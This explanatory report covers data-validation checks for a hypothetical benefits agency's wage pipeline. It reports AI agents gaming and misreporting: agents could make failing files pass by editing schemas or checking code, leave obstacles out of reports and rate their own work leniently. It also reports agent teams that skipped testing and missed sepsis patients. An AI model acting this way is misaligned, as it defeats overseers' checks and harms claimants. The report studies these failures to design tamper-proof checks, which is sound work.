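*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals and found gene name errors in 704 of the 3,597 papers with gene lists (19.6%). *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) later found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%).

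The problem had not necessarily become more common, because the later study covered many more journals and its software also recognised gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, and that number can appear if someone changes the cell's format. In the later study, the yearly share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% from 2014 to 2020, so the publicity after 2016 seems to have made little difference.

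These files would pass most arrival checks. No rows are missing, "2-Sep" is valid text, and the hash matches if the damage happened before the file was sent. A check against the official list of gene names would catch the error. People can also sort the column, which brings dates and numbers to the top.

Some gene names cannot be recovered from the damaged column alone. For example, Excel could turn the names of two different genes, MARCH1 and MARC1, into 1-Mar. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 contained no other information that could identify the original names.

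The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves names for human genes, had tried to teach people to change Excel's settings but decided that it could not reach everyone, so it changed the names instead. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020*, in 2019 it changed the MARCH genes to MARCHF, the SEPT genes to SEPTIN and DEC1 to DELEC1, among others. *The importance of being the HGNC* puts the total at 27 genes.

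Errors continued after the renaming. *Gene Updater*, which describes a repair tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files that contained gene names and were published by journals in June 2022. The sample was small and came from a dashboard that tracks these errors, so the true share may have been lower. SSPsyGene's *How the Gene-Symbol Parser Works* explains that the database's import program still has to handle entries such as "9-Sep".

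In October 2023, Microsoft widely released an Excel setting that turns off automatic conversion, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Windows Central's *Scientists and data enthusiasts rejoice* notes that the setting does not work while a macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) is running. An automated import that relies on macros can therefore still alter data.

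Other programs have also changed how they handle gene names. In the 2016 study, LibreOffice converted them and Google Sheets did not, but by 2021 the reverse was true. An agency should therefore repeat its tests after a software update. Its own data could include a case reference such as MAR12, which looks like a date, or an identity number that loses its leading zeros when a spreadsheet treats it as a number. The rule that identity numbers have nine characters would catch the missing zeros.

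### Checks learned from past data

Writing rules by hand takes a long time when a table has hundreds of columns, so technology companies have built tools that analyze past data and suggest rules.

*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* (2018) introduced Deequ, an Amazon tool that lets engineers declare rules for their data, for example that a review number must never repeat or that a country code must be one of five. Deequ can also profile a dataset and suggest rules. Google developed TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) for the data that train its machine-learning models. By 2019, hundreds of Google's product teams used its validation system to check several petabytes of data a day, according to *Data Validation for Machine Learning*.

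Suggested rules can fit the old data too closely. In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) gave TFDV a column of dates from March 2019, and it proposed a rule that allowed only those dates, so the first file in April would have failed. When they ran the suggested rules unedited on Microsoft's production data, TFDV raised false alarms on more than 90% of text columns and Deequ on more than 20%. Google's TFDV documentation does advise developers to review the rules first.

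Song and He's own tool looks for similar columns in a large collection of tables and chooses a more general pattern. For the dates, the pattern is three letters, two digits and four digits. They estimate that this approach suits about two-thirds of text columns. The rest contain natural language, such as company names, which rarely follows a pattern.

Two years later, Tu and colleagues built a tool at Microsoft that learns from a pipeline's previous runs. It calculates a statistic for each run, such as the share of cells that are filled in, and sets a range around the average. A standard result called Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a good file will fall outside the range:

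chance of a false alarm ≤ (σ / β)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the statistic in past runs, and β is the distance from the average to either end of the range. Suppose 90% of cells are filled in on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A range of 85% to 95% then gives a false-alarm rate of at most (1/5)², or 4%. A range of 80% to 100% cuts the maximum to 1% but lets more real faults through.

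The formula gives a wide range because it works for a distribution of any shape. If the statistic follows a bell curve, a range of about 87.4% to 92.6% is enough for a 1% false-alarm rate. The tool uses tighter formulas like this for some statistics.

To choose among checks, the tool damages copies of the data in 60 ways, for example by adding blanks or changing units. It then looks for a combination of checks that catches as much of the damage as possible while keeping the total false-alarm rate within a set limit, such as 0.1% per column. It assumes that past runs were free of faults, so if an agency's wage file had always been wrong, the tool would treat the error as normal. It was worst at catching small random changes to individual characters, which barely affect any statistic.

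In Tu and colleagues' tests, the Google and Amazon tools raised few false alarms but missed many faults. Song and He had found the opposite problem, too many false alarms. The two studies used different settings and test data, and both came from Microsoft, which uses part of Song and He's technology in one of its products. Together, they give an agency good reason to test suggested rules on its own files before relying on them.

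Newer tools try to learn what the data mean or how programs use them. *Auto-Test* (Chen and He, 2025) learns rules about types of content from large collections of tables, then applies them to new tables without needing an expert to write rules for each one. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses a language model to read the program that will receive the data and identify its assumptions about them. In the paper's example, a program emails everyone with a completed booking, so each completed booking needs an email address. A tool that checks only the data can easily miss that rule.

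Chen and colleagues tested this on 63 pieces of code, each with one good and one bad dataset.

| Method | False alarms on 63 good datasets | Misses on 63 bad datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 19 | 36 |
| TFDV | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 with a single instruction | 33 | 6 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 2 | 15 |

The researchers designed the test around assumptions hidden in code, which favours tools that read it. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. Still, an agency would have to consider the trade-off in the results. A single instruction to the model produced rules that were too strict, while PrismaDV avoided nearly all the false alarms but missed almost a quarter of the bad datasets. Learning rules from code carries another risk. If the agency's program wrongly treats a blank wage as zero, a tool that reads the program may produce a rule that accepts blanks.

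Older tools remain in use alongside these research systems. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (2026) covers recent versions of Deequ and Great Expectations. Great Expectations lets people write readable rules and produces reports as web pages, which helps when a benefits official, and not only an engineer, has to approve the rules. Amazon, Google and Databricks also offer data checks in their cloud services.

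### How many false alarms staff can handle

Suppose the agency runs 200 checks a day across all its files, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on good data. On average, staff will get 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So there will be a false alarm on about 87% of days. Lower rates make a large difference:

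| False-alarm rate per check | Average per day | Days with at least one | False alarms per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |

The last column assumes one real fault every 50 days. At the 1% rate, staff would have to investigate 100 false alarms for each real one, and many would stop looking carefully long before they reached a real fault. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at a large technology company abandoned an earlier checking tool because they had to keep adjusting its limits by hand.

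In practice, checks are rarely independent, so one fault or unusual day that affects 30 related columns can set off 30 alarms at once. Shankar and colleagues therefore group related columns before deciding whether to raise an alarm. In tests on two of the company's pipelines, the share of alarms that were real was on average 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method.

These calculations apply mainly to statistical checks, such as comparisons of distributions. A mismatched row count or hash is almost always a real discrepancy, so an agency can add exact checks like these without adding many false alarms.

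### What to do when a file fails

When a file fails a check, the agency can block the whole file, quarantine some of its rows or let the file through with a warning. It should choose the response for each check in advance, when nobody is under pressure to get the payments out.

The pipeline should block a file when the fault may affect any row, as when the file fails its count or hash check or covers the wrong period. Blocking leaves the pipeline without current data. The agency should not fill the gap with last month's wages, which may be out of date. It can keep paying claimants as before and postpone comparing wages until a good file arrives.

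Quarantine works when a program can identify the bad rows, such as 40 wages without an identity number. But if the next step finds no wage for those 40 people and enters zero, the rule may suspend their payments. The agency needs to mark claims without a usable wage as "not checked" and exclude them from the suspension rule. It should also block the file if more than a set share of rows, such as 0.5%, is quarantined, because a fault that affects 900 people may well have damaged other rows that passed.

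A warning suits a change that is unusual but plausible, such as a slightly larger share of high wages than in previous years. Someone has to be responsible for reading the warning before the agency suspends any payments.

Explaining one alarm doesn't show that the rest of the data are sound. In an invented example from Chen and colleagues, a check holds back a batch of bookings because it contains the unfamiliar location "GER". The engineers find that the value is valid and release the batch. A machine-learning program then crashes because the revenue figures are all identical and it tries to divide by their standard deviation, which is zero.

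### Whether an agent may repair a changed schema

When a supplier renames a column, an AI agent can often work out what happened and adapt the pipeline. In an example from *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, agents compare the new schema with the last working one, identify the renamed field, find a similar incident from four months earlier, and list the 14 models and two dashboards at risk. The design includes an approval step at which the system consults an engineer.

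*Grounded Inference* (2026) proposes that an agent write new code to read the changed file, run it in an isolated test environment and compare the output with the supplier's documentation. This check would catch code that crashes or breaks a documented rule, but it offers less protection when the documentation is wrong. In the DiscRun-Bench tests described earlier, agents almost never reported a mismatch between a file and its documentation.

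Some evidence suggests that automatic repair can work. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a related problem, changes to the schemas of the tools a model uses. A program checked each of the model's requests and asked for a repair only if the request was invalid or incomplete. This fixed 19 of 22 failures on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another, and the researchers saw no harm to requests that were already correct. However, a repair that starts only after a failed check does nothing about a change that passes the check, such as a switch to running totals.

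Data files are harder in one respect, because an incorrect repair can produce a valid file. Suppose the column "pay" disappears in April and the agent has to replace it with one of two new columns, "pay_period" and "pay_to_date". Both contain the same amounts in April, so the row count, total and distribution will look right whichever it picks. If it picks "pay_to_date", the wages will be wrong from May, because that column will then include pay from earlier months.

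For a pipeline that can stop people's benefits, a sensible rule is to let the agent make only changes that cannot affect a value or its meaning, such as restoring the column order. For anything else, including a renamed column, it can prepare a repair on a copy of the file, run every check and show a person the results. The original file should stay blocked until that person has confirmed the change with the supplier. This will sometimes delay a file over a harmless new name, but a late wage comparison does claimants much less harm than a wrong one. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025), which sets out a plan for pipelines that adapt themselves, describes assuring their correctness as a major unsolved research challenge.

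The agent should not be able to edit the contract. TensorFlow (2018) explains that when TFDV finds an anomaly, developers can correct the data or update the schema to accept a legitimate change. An agent whose task is to get the pipeline running again can always make a failing file pass by updating the schema.

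## Checking what the agent did to the data

An agent can damage a file that passed every arrival check, for example when it cleans the values or joins them to other records. The agent's report that it finished the work does not show that the result is right. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had a language model write 300 database queries. Of these, 249 ran without an error, but only 66 returned the right answer.

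### Stating the computation before running it

Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent write an execution contract, a short structured record of what it intends to compute, before it runs anything. A data contract covers what a supplier sends, whereas an execution contract covers what the agent will do with it. For the hypothetical benefits agency, it could look like this:

| Part | Wage comparison for June 2026 |
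|---|---|
| Task | Put each claim's declared earnings beside the pay in the wage file |
| Population | All 200,000 claims, including those without an employer |
| Period | Pay received from 1 to 30 June |
| Fields | Identity number and declared earnings from the claims; identity number and pay from the wage file |
| Join | On the identity number, keeping every claim |
| Filters | None |
| Calculation | Add up each claimant's pay; leave it blank if there is no wage row |
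| Order of steps | Add up pay, join, compare |
| Expected result | 200,000 rows, one per claimant |

The last line, which is not in Dutta and Moharir's example, is useful because a program can check it in a second. A benefits official can read the other lines without knowing SQL. A program can also compare the contract with the query, and stop the agent if the contract requires keeping every claim but the query keeps only those with a match.

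The agent should normally write the contract from the request and the schema before it sees any values, because once it has seen the results it can adjust a vague plan to fit them. Some tasks, such as looking for duplicates, require the agent to see the values first. For these, the contract should record why the agent needed access and how seeing the values changed the plan. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

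After the run, seven tests apply to the record of the computation, which Dutta and Moharir call a trace.

| Test | Example of a failure at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The record leaves out which month the pay covers |
| Executable | The agent kept a description in words and no query |
| Schema-valid | The query uses a "net_pay" field that the wage file lacks |
| Operator-faithful | The query takes a claimant's highest wage instead of adding the wages up |
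| Replayable | A second run on the same data picks a different one of two tied jobs |
| Answer-consistent | The query finds 4,000 mismatches and the agent reports 400 |
| Auditable | The agency kept only the final list of suspensions |

A right answer can still fail these tests. Suppose the agent forgets to restrict the wages to June, but the file happens to contain only June. The result is correct until somebody loads two months at once. Dutta and Moharir measured how often this kind of thing happens:

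share of right answers with an invalid computation = right answers whose trace fails ÷ all right answers

They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 100 database questions under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Right answers | With an invalid computation | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5% to 76.9% |
| Summarise the steps, then write the query | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4% to 79.3% |
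| Write an execution contract, then the query | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6% to 67.2% |

The intervals overlap so much that the experiment cannot show whether the contract helped. The model was also weak, getting at most 24 of 100 answers right, and the researchers deliberately kept the set-up simple. Their checking program compared each query with one reference query and sometimes counted an equally valid query as wrong, so the true share of wrong computations may be lower. The experiment is still good evidence that a correct result on one day's data does not prove that the query is sound.

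Even with a written contract, the model produced some queries that departed from it, for example by leaving out a filter. An agency therefore needs a program that checks the queries against the contract, because without one the contract only adds to what someone has to read.

### A join that loses some claimants and repeats others

In the ELT-Bench tests by Zanoli and colleagues, the wrong type of join caused about a third of the agent's own errors. The benefits agency could have the same problem if its wage file contains one row per job instead of one per claimant. Suppose 3,600 of the 180,000 claimants in the file have two jobs. The file then has 183,600 rows, and the result depends on how the agent joins it to the 200,000 claims.

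| What the agent does | Rows in the result | Different claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the tables and keeps all claims | 203,600 | 200,000 |
| Joins the tables and keeps only matches | 183,600 | 180,000 |
| Adds up each person's pay, then joins and keeps all claims | 200,000 | 200,000 |

In the first case, 20,000 claimants have no wage row, 176,400 have one and 3,600 have two, so the total is 20,000 + 176,400 + 7,200 = 203,600 rows. Someone who earns £500 in one job and £400 in another, and has correctly declared £900, appears twice. Neither row matches the declaration, so the rule suspends the payment.

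The second case is harder to notice. The result has the same number of rows and the same total pay as the wage file, so an agent that compares its output only with that file will report that everything reconciles, even though 20,000 claimants are missing. If a later step pays only the claims in the result, those claimants will lose their benefit.

Looking at a few rows is unlikely to reveal the fault. Only 1.8% of the claims have two wage rows, so a random sample of ten has about an 83% chance of containing none of them (0.982¹⁰). Small test files can hide the fault as well. *Pipeline Denotational Design* gives the example of a join between sales by channel and sales by product. A customer who used two channels and bought three products on the same day would get six rows, which inflates revenue and unit counts. If the customer used one channel and bought one product, as in many test files,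 the totals are right.

Losses and duplicates can also cancel out. Suppose the agent keeps all claims and gets 203,600 rows. A later cleaning step then drops 3,600 claims from one local office because the office writes identity numbers in lower case. None of these claims are from people with two jobs, so the result has 200,000 rows, as the execution contract requires, but only 196,400 different claimants. An exact match like this would be a coincidence, but if the check allows a difference of 0.5%, or 1,000 rows, any loss between 2,600 and 4,600 rows will pass.

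Comparing the identity numbers themselves reveals the fault. A program should produce three lists: numbers in the claims but not in the result, numbers in the result but not in the claims, and numbers that appear more than once in the result. All three should be empty. Here the first and third lists would each contain 3,600 numbers, and staff could see from the first that one office was affected.

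This comparison does not show whether each person has the right wage. To check that, the program can add up the pay under each identity number in the wage file and compare each total with that person's pay in the result. This would reveal swapped wages. It would also reveal a wage that the agent had matched by name and date of birth, because the wage file does not list that pay under the person's number. It would miss a wage that the employer had reported under the wrong number.

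### Rejecting an operation before it runs

Some faults are easier to prevent than to catch afterward. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, software that sits between an agent and its data and can block an operation.

RADAR starts by surveying the available files. It records where each piece of content came from and whether it has read the whole file or only part of it. The agent then works using eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column, running a query and submitting an answer. For a query, it must name the tables it will use and the table it will create. After each operation, RADAR stores what it observed, including the columns and number of rows, and uses this to check later operations.

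It rejects any query that refers to a column none of the tables has. It also stops the agent from joining two multi-row tables without a matching condition, unless the agent explicitly asks for every combination of rows. An agent without this check tried to put two top-five rankings side by side and got a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five.

Filter values need more care because RADAR may not have a complete list of a column's values. Suppose the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States". If RADAR has a complete list and it contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If the list comes from a preview of only the first part of the column, "United States" could still appear further down and the query could be valid, so RADAR lets it run. RADAR treats a list as complete only when it contains as many different values as the whole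 column and the column has a limited number of values.

Other problems show up only after a query runs. If a join returns no rows, RADAR gives the agent details about the values being matched. The agent then decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct. RADAR can also try to repair a query that crashes, but it rejects the repair if the new query reads from different sources.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, using the same language model for both. Across 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors, which were among the 580 failed runs mentioned earlier, while RADAR made 289. The number of runs that delivered nothing was 84 with DS-STAR and 24 with RADAR.

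Much of the improvement came from the initial survey. When the researchers limited it to basic information about the files, silent errors rose from 289 to 409. Turning off the checks, feedback and repairs instead raised them from 289 to 377.

Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. Choosing the wrong data or the wrong scope remained the most frequent silent error, falling only from 17.6% to 15.6%, probably because the software can detect that a value doesn't exist but can't detect that the agent needed a different one. If the agent picks March's wage file instead of June's, every column and value it asks for will be there. To catch this, a program needs the period from the execution contract and the dates in the file.

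Even with RADAR, 27% of the tasks ended in a silent error. The researchers looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero, so counting those in partly correct results may raise that figure.

### Other ways to test the result

An agency can also test the agent's work from outside, without following each operation. The costs below are rough.

| Method | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up data with known answers | A day or two to write, seconds to run | Cases nobody thought of |
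| Round trip | One more run for each change | Changes that cannot be undone, and errors that cancel on the way back |
| Seeded errors | A few hours for each test, on a separate copy | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Second program written separately | About twice the programming | A misreading that both programs share |
| Self-review | One more request to the model | Whatever the agent misunderstood the first time |
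| Review by another model | One more request, to a second model | Mistakes that both models make |

Tests on made-up data are the best place to start because staff can repeat them after every change to the agent or its instructions. Twenty invented claimants could include someone with two jobs, someone with no employer, someone whose wage is blank, someone whose wage is zero, and two people who share a name and date of birth. A benefits official works out the right result for each claimant by hand, and the agent should not have access to those results.

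In a round trip, the method behind DELEGATE-52, the agent makes a change and then reverses it, and the result is compared with the original. This suits changes of format, such as splitting a file by region. But if the agent also multiplies every wage by 100 when splitting the file and divides by 100 when rejoining it, the result will match the original even though the split files were wrong.

Staff can test the checks by seeding a copy of the data with known errors. Suppose they plant 50 errors in a copy of the wage file and the checks find 40, or 80%. If the same checks find eight real errors, the best guess is that there are ten in total (8 ÷ 0.8) and two were missed. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is usually optimistic because people tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about.

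A second program is a stronger test, but two programs can fail on the same cases. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had coding agents from five products write it in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 screening tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million more cases.

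Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different language or product often made no difference, and some pairs of programs failed on exactly the same cases.

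A second program was still worth having. Taking a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. One program that passed all 200 screening cases later failed 10,469 of the million. For payments, stopping when two programs disagree is safer than letting a majority decide, because the disagreement may mean that the request is ambiguous.

A second program cannot resolve an ambiguous request. If the request is for "earnings in March", both programs may use the wrong meaning. The agency can reduce this risk by having someone who knows the benefit rules write the second calculation, even if it covers only 50 claims in a spreadsheet.

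### When reviewers make the same mistake

Self-review takes little effort but tends to be lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten advanced models and found that they often rated code and actions more favourably when these appeared as their own work. The effect was strongest when a model had just produced the work, and much weaker or absent for work by other models or people. A test that uses other people's code can therefore make an agent look more critical of its own work than it is.

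*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends a review in a new session, where the model is given only the finished work and not its earlier reasoning. This should reduce the bias, but the same model may well misread the schema the same way again, so the reviewing session should also receive the execution contract and the original request.

Using another model addresses that problem only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of errors that two reviewers both miss:

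share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the wage file has 1,000 wrong wages and each reviewer misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 1%, or 10 wages. If they always miss the same ones, ρ is 1 and both miss 10%, or 100 wages, so the second reviewer catches no additional errors. If ρ is 0.3, both miss 37 wages.

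Real correlations are closer to that middle case. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether factual claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal states. One way of reading them gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another reading method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

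In the wage example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the number of errors that both reviewers miss from 42 to 33. Halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would cut it to 20. An agency choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to how many seeded errors it catches than to which company made it.

More reviewers do not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

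effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

People also disagree on these language tasks, so the percentages will differ for wage files. Better models may not remove the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to make the same errors.

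### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Agencies may divide a pipeline among several agents, with one cleaning the claims data, another cleaning the wage data and a third joining the two. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of division affects safety. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below a set limit. The limit was too low to allow both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

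The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished program on real data. They therefore noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. Many kept to their own part of the task. The average gap between teams and single agents across the five models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

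Having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when they were told to look for safety issues. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one programmer the job of testing the complete program, with the authority to change any part of it.

This explanation held up less well in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gaps were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and the lack of testing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from Anthropic, and neither task involved benefits data. But the same thing could easily happen to a wage file. Each agent might complete its own step as instructed while 20,000 claimants disappear between two steps. One agent should be responsible for comparing the claims that enter the first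 step with those that leave the last.

### Checks the agent cannot edit

An agent may deliver the wrong figure even when it has information about a problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue matched certain conditions. The catalogue's software sometimes ignored a condition and returned a plausible but wrong count.

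A simple sum can reveal when a database has ignored a query's condition. The number of records that meet the condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. At the benefits agency, 180,000 claims have a wage row and 20,000 do not, for a total of 200,000. If the database ignores the condition, both queries return 200,000 and the sum is 400,000. When a field can be blank, the sum must also include a count of the blanks.

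The researchers varied what happened with this check and with other safeguards on seven openly available models.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| The agent's own model reviews each request | 73.8% |
| A program runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The agent runs the check itself | 56.2% |
| A program warns the agent, whose instructions allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
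| A program withholds any count that fails the check | 1.7% |

Of the wrong answers that followed a warning, 40% mentioned it, so the agents had often noticed the warning. Three more capable models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, had the same weakness. They gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without a safeguard and 0.5% of the time when the program withheld bad counts.

Withholding a count prevents a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. With a faulty catalogue, the share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% because the system mostly gave no number. The check also missed some faults it was not designed for, and in a test with six new kinds of fault, 24.5% of answers were still wrong. Automatic repair was riskier in that test because it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

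The checks that decide whether data move on should therefore be ordinary code that runs outside the agent. At the benefits agency, this code should compare the query with the execution contract, compare identity numbers and each person's pay before and after every join, run the made-up claimants through the pipeline, and block the result if any check fails. Models can still raise alarms when they review case notes or look for misunderstood requests, where exact rules are hard to write, but they should not be able to cancel an alarm.

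Code can also inspect a command before the agent runs it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checking program on 9,930 commands like those agents run. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also stopped 10.0% of the valid ones. The simplest checks, which looked for bad syntax and programs that did not exist, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. These checks need little enough computation to run on every command, but a valid command can still delete the wrong rows.

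As with the data contract, the agent should not have permission to change the checking code, the expected results or the allowed differences, because it could make a failed check pass by editing them. The checks should run under a separate account and read the files directly instead of relying on the agent's row counts. An agent may suggest a new check or point out a faulty one, but a person should approve the change. These limits also apply to an agent in charge of a whole team's work, although the one in the sepsis study could edit any file.

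The source data should be read-only for the same reason. If the agent deletes 3,600 awkward rows from the wage file before the join, comparing the data before and after the join won't reveal the loss, because the rows are missing from both sides. If the agent can write only to a copy, the original still contains those rows, and its hash shows whether anyone has changed it. Staff can then rerun the recorded query on the same data, as the "replayable" test requires.

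## Passing doubt on to the decision

Some records remain doubtful after every check. An employer may report a wage without an identity number, or two sources may give different pay for the same month. Whoever decides on the payment needs to know which records are doubtful.

### What the agent should report

Every value should carry a flag if there is a reason to doubt it. Four flags cover most cases at the hypothetical benefits agency.

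| Flag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A value should exist, but the agent has none | The claimant has an employer, but no wage arrived |
| Inferred | The agent worked out or chose the value | The agent matched a wage by name and date of birth |
| Conflicting | Two sources disagree | The wage file shows £900 and a payslip shows £1,200 |
| Unverified | A required check has not taken place | A claimant gave the figure by phone and nobody has seen the payslip |

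The 20,000 claimants without an employer need a separate marker, "not applicable", because a blank wage is correct for them.

The agent should deliver a one-page summary with the data. For June, it might list 40 claims as missing, 300 as inferred, 120 as conflicting, 400 as unverified and 199,140 with no flag. These add up to 200,000, so staff can see that every claim is accounted for. If the agent received 180,060 wage rows and delivered 180,000, the summary should list the other 60 and give the reason, such as "claim closed in May".

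The summary should also list the agent's assumptions and how many claims each one affects. An assumption that affects 41,000 claims, such as treating pay dated 30 June as June pay, deserves more attention than one that affects three.

When the data cannot settle the matter, the agent should abstain, which means declining to give a value or verdict and saying why. If it can find only March's wage file, it should report that June's file is missing and give no comparison for June. *EARS* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, also pairs abstention with an explanation. Staff can use the explanation to decide whether to look for a file, ask the claimant or wait.

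Agents sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports, so ordinary code should set as many flags as possible. A program can mark a wage as missing when the claim names an employer and the wage file has no matching row, whatever the agent reports.

### How flags get lost

Most flags disappear through routine programming. Suppose a table has one column for pay and another for its flag. A later step uses only the pay, so its author copies that column without the flag. If the next program turns blanks into zeros, a claimant who declared £900 but whose pay is blank in the table seems to have earned nothing, and the rule suspends the payment. Spreadsheet exports and monthly totals can lose flags in the same way.

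The wording of the suspension rule determines whether people lose payments when data is missing. A programmer might write "suspend if the figures disagree, unless the wage is flagged as missing". If the flag column disappears, the exception never applies, and people whose wages are missing can lose their payments. A safer rule is "suspend only if the figures disagree and the wage is marked as verified", because nobody loses a payment if the column that marks wages as verified disappears.

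| What reaches the rule | "Suspend unless flagged as missing" | "Suspend only if marked as verified" |
|---|---|---|
| £0, marked "missing" | No suspension | No suspension |
| £0, with the flag lost | Suspension | No suspension |
| £700, marked "verified" | Suspension | Suspension |

The agency can also make the loss easier to detect. The schema for every table in the pipeline should require a non-blank status for each wage, so a table missing one fails its check. When a program combines values, the result should keep the most serious flag. If a claimant has two jobs and one wage is inferred, the total should be marked as inferred too. Staff can then count the flags before and after each step, and test the whole pipeline with an invented claimant whose wage is missing.

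Once the decision is blocked, the 860 flagged claims still need a named owner and a deadline. Otherwise they will sit in a queue that nobody reads, as the veterans' medical orders did. Some of those claimants may also be receiving money they aren't entitled to.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Many systems ask the model for a percentage as well as a flag, for example "95% confident that this wage is £900". The percentage is useful as a probability only if the model is calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition:

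probability that the answer is right, given stated confidence p = p

If an agent is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 wages it reports with 90% confidence should be right. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If only 700 of those 1,000 wages are right, the gap is 20 points. If the agent reports another 1,000 wages with 60% confidence and 500 are right, the gap for that group is 10 points, and the error across all 2,000 is 15 points.

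A badly calibrated model can still give higher confidence scores to its right answers than to its wrong ones. That ranking is enough to decide which records staff should check first.

The closest evidence to benefits work comes from *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), which tested GPT-4o on extracting fields such as dates, addresses and tax numbers from scanned invoices. GPT-4o got about 27% of the fields wrong. Kumar then compared methods for telling the correct fields from the incorrect ones. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a correct field above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

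| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.692 |
| Average probability the model gave to the words it produced | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five repeated readings | 0.744 |
| Classifier using the quality of the scanned text | 0.896 |
| Classifier combining all the signals | 0.928 |

A 50% cut-off on the model's stated confidence let through nearly everything, including the errors. Scan quality was a much better filter because many errors came from text that was hard to read, and a model can misread a digit and still report high confidence.

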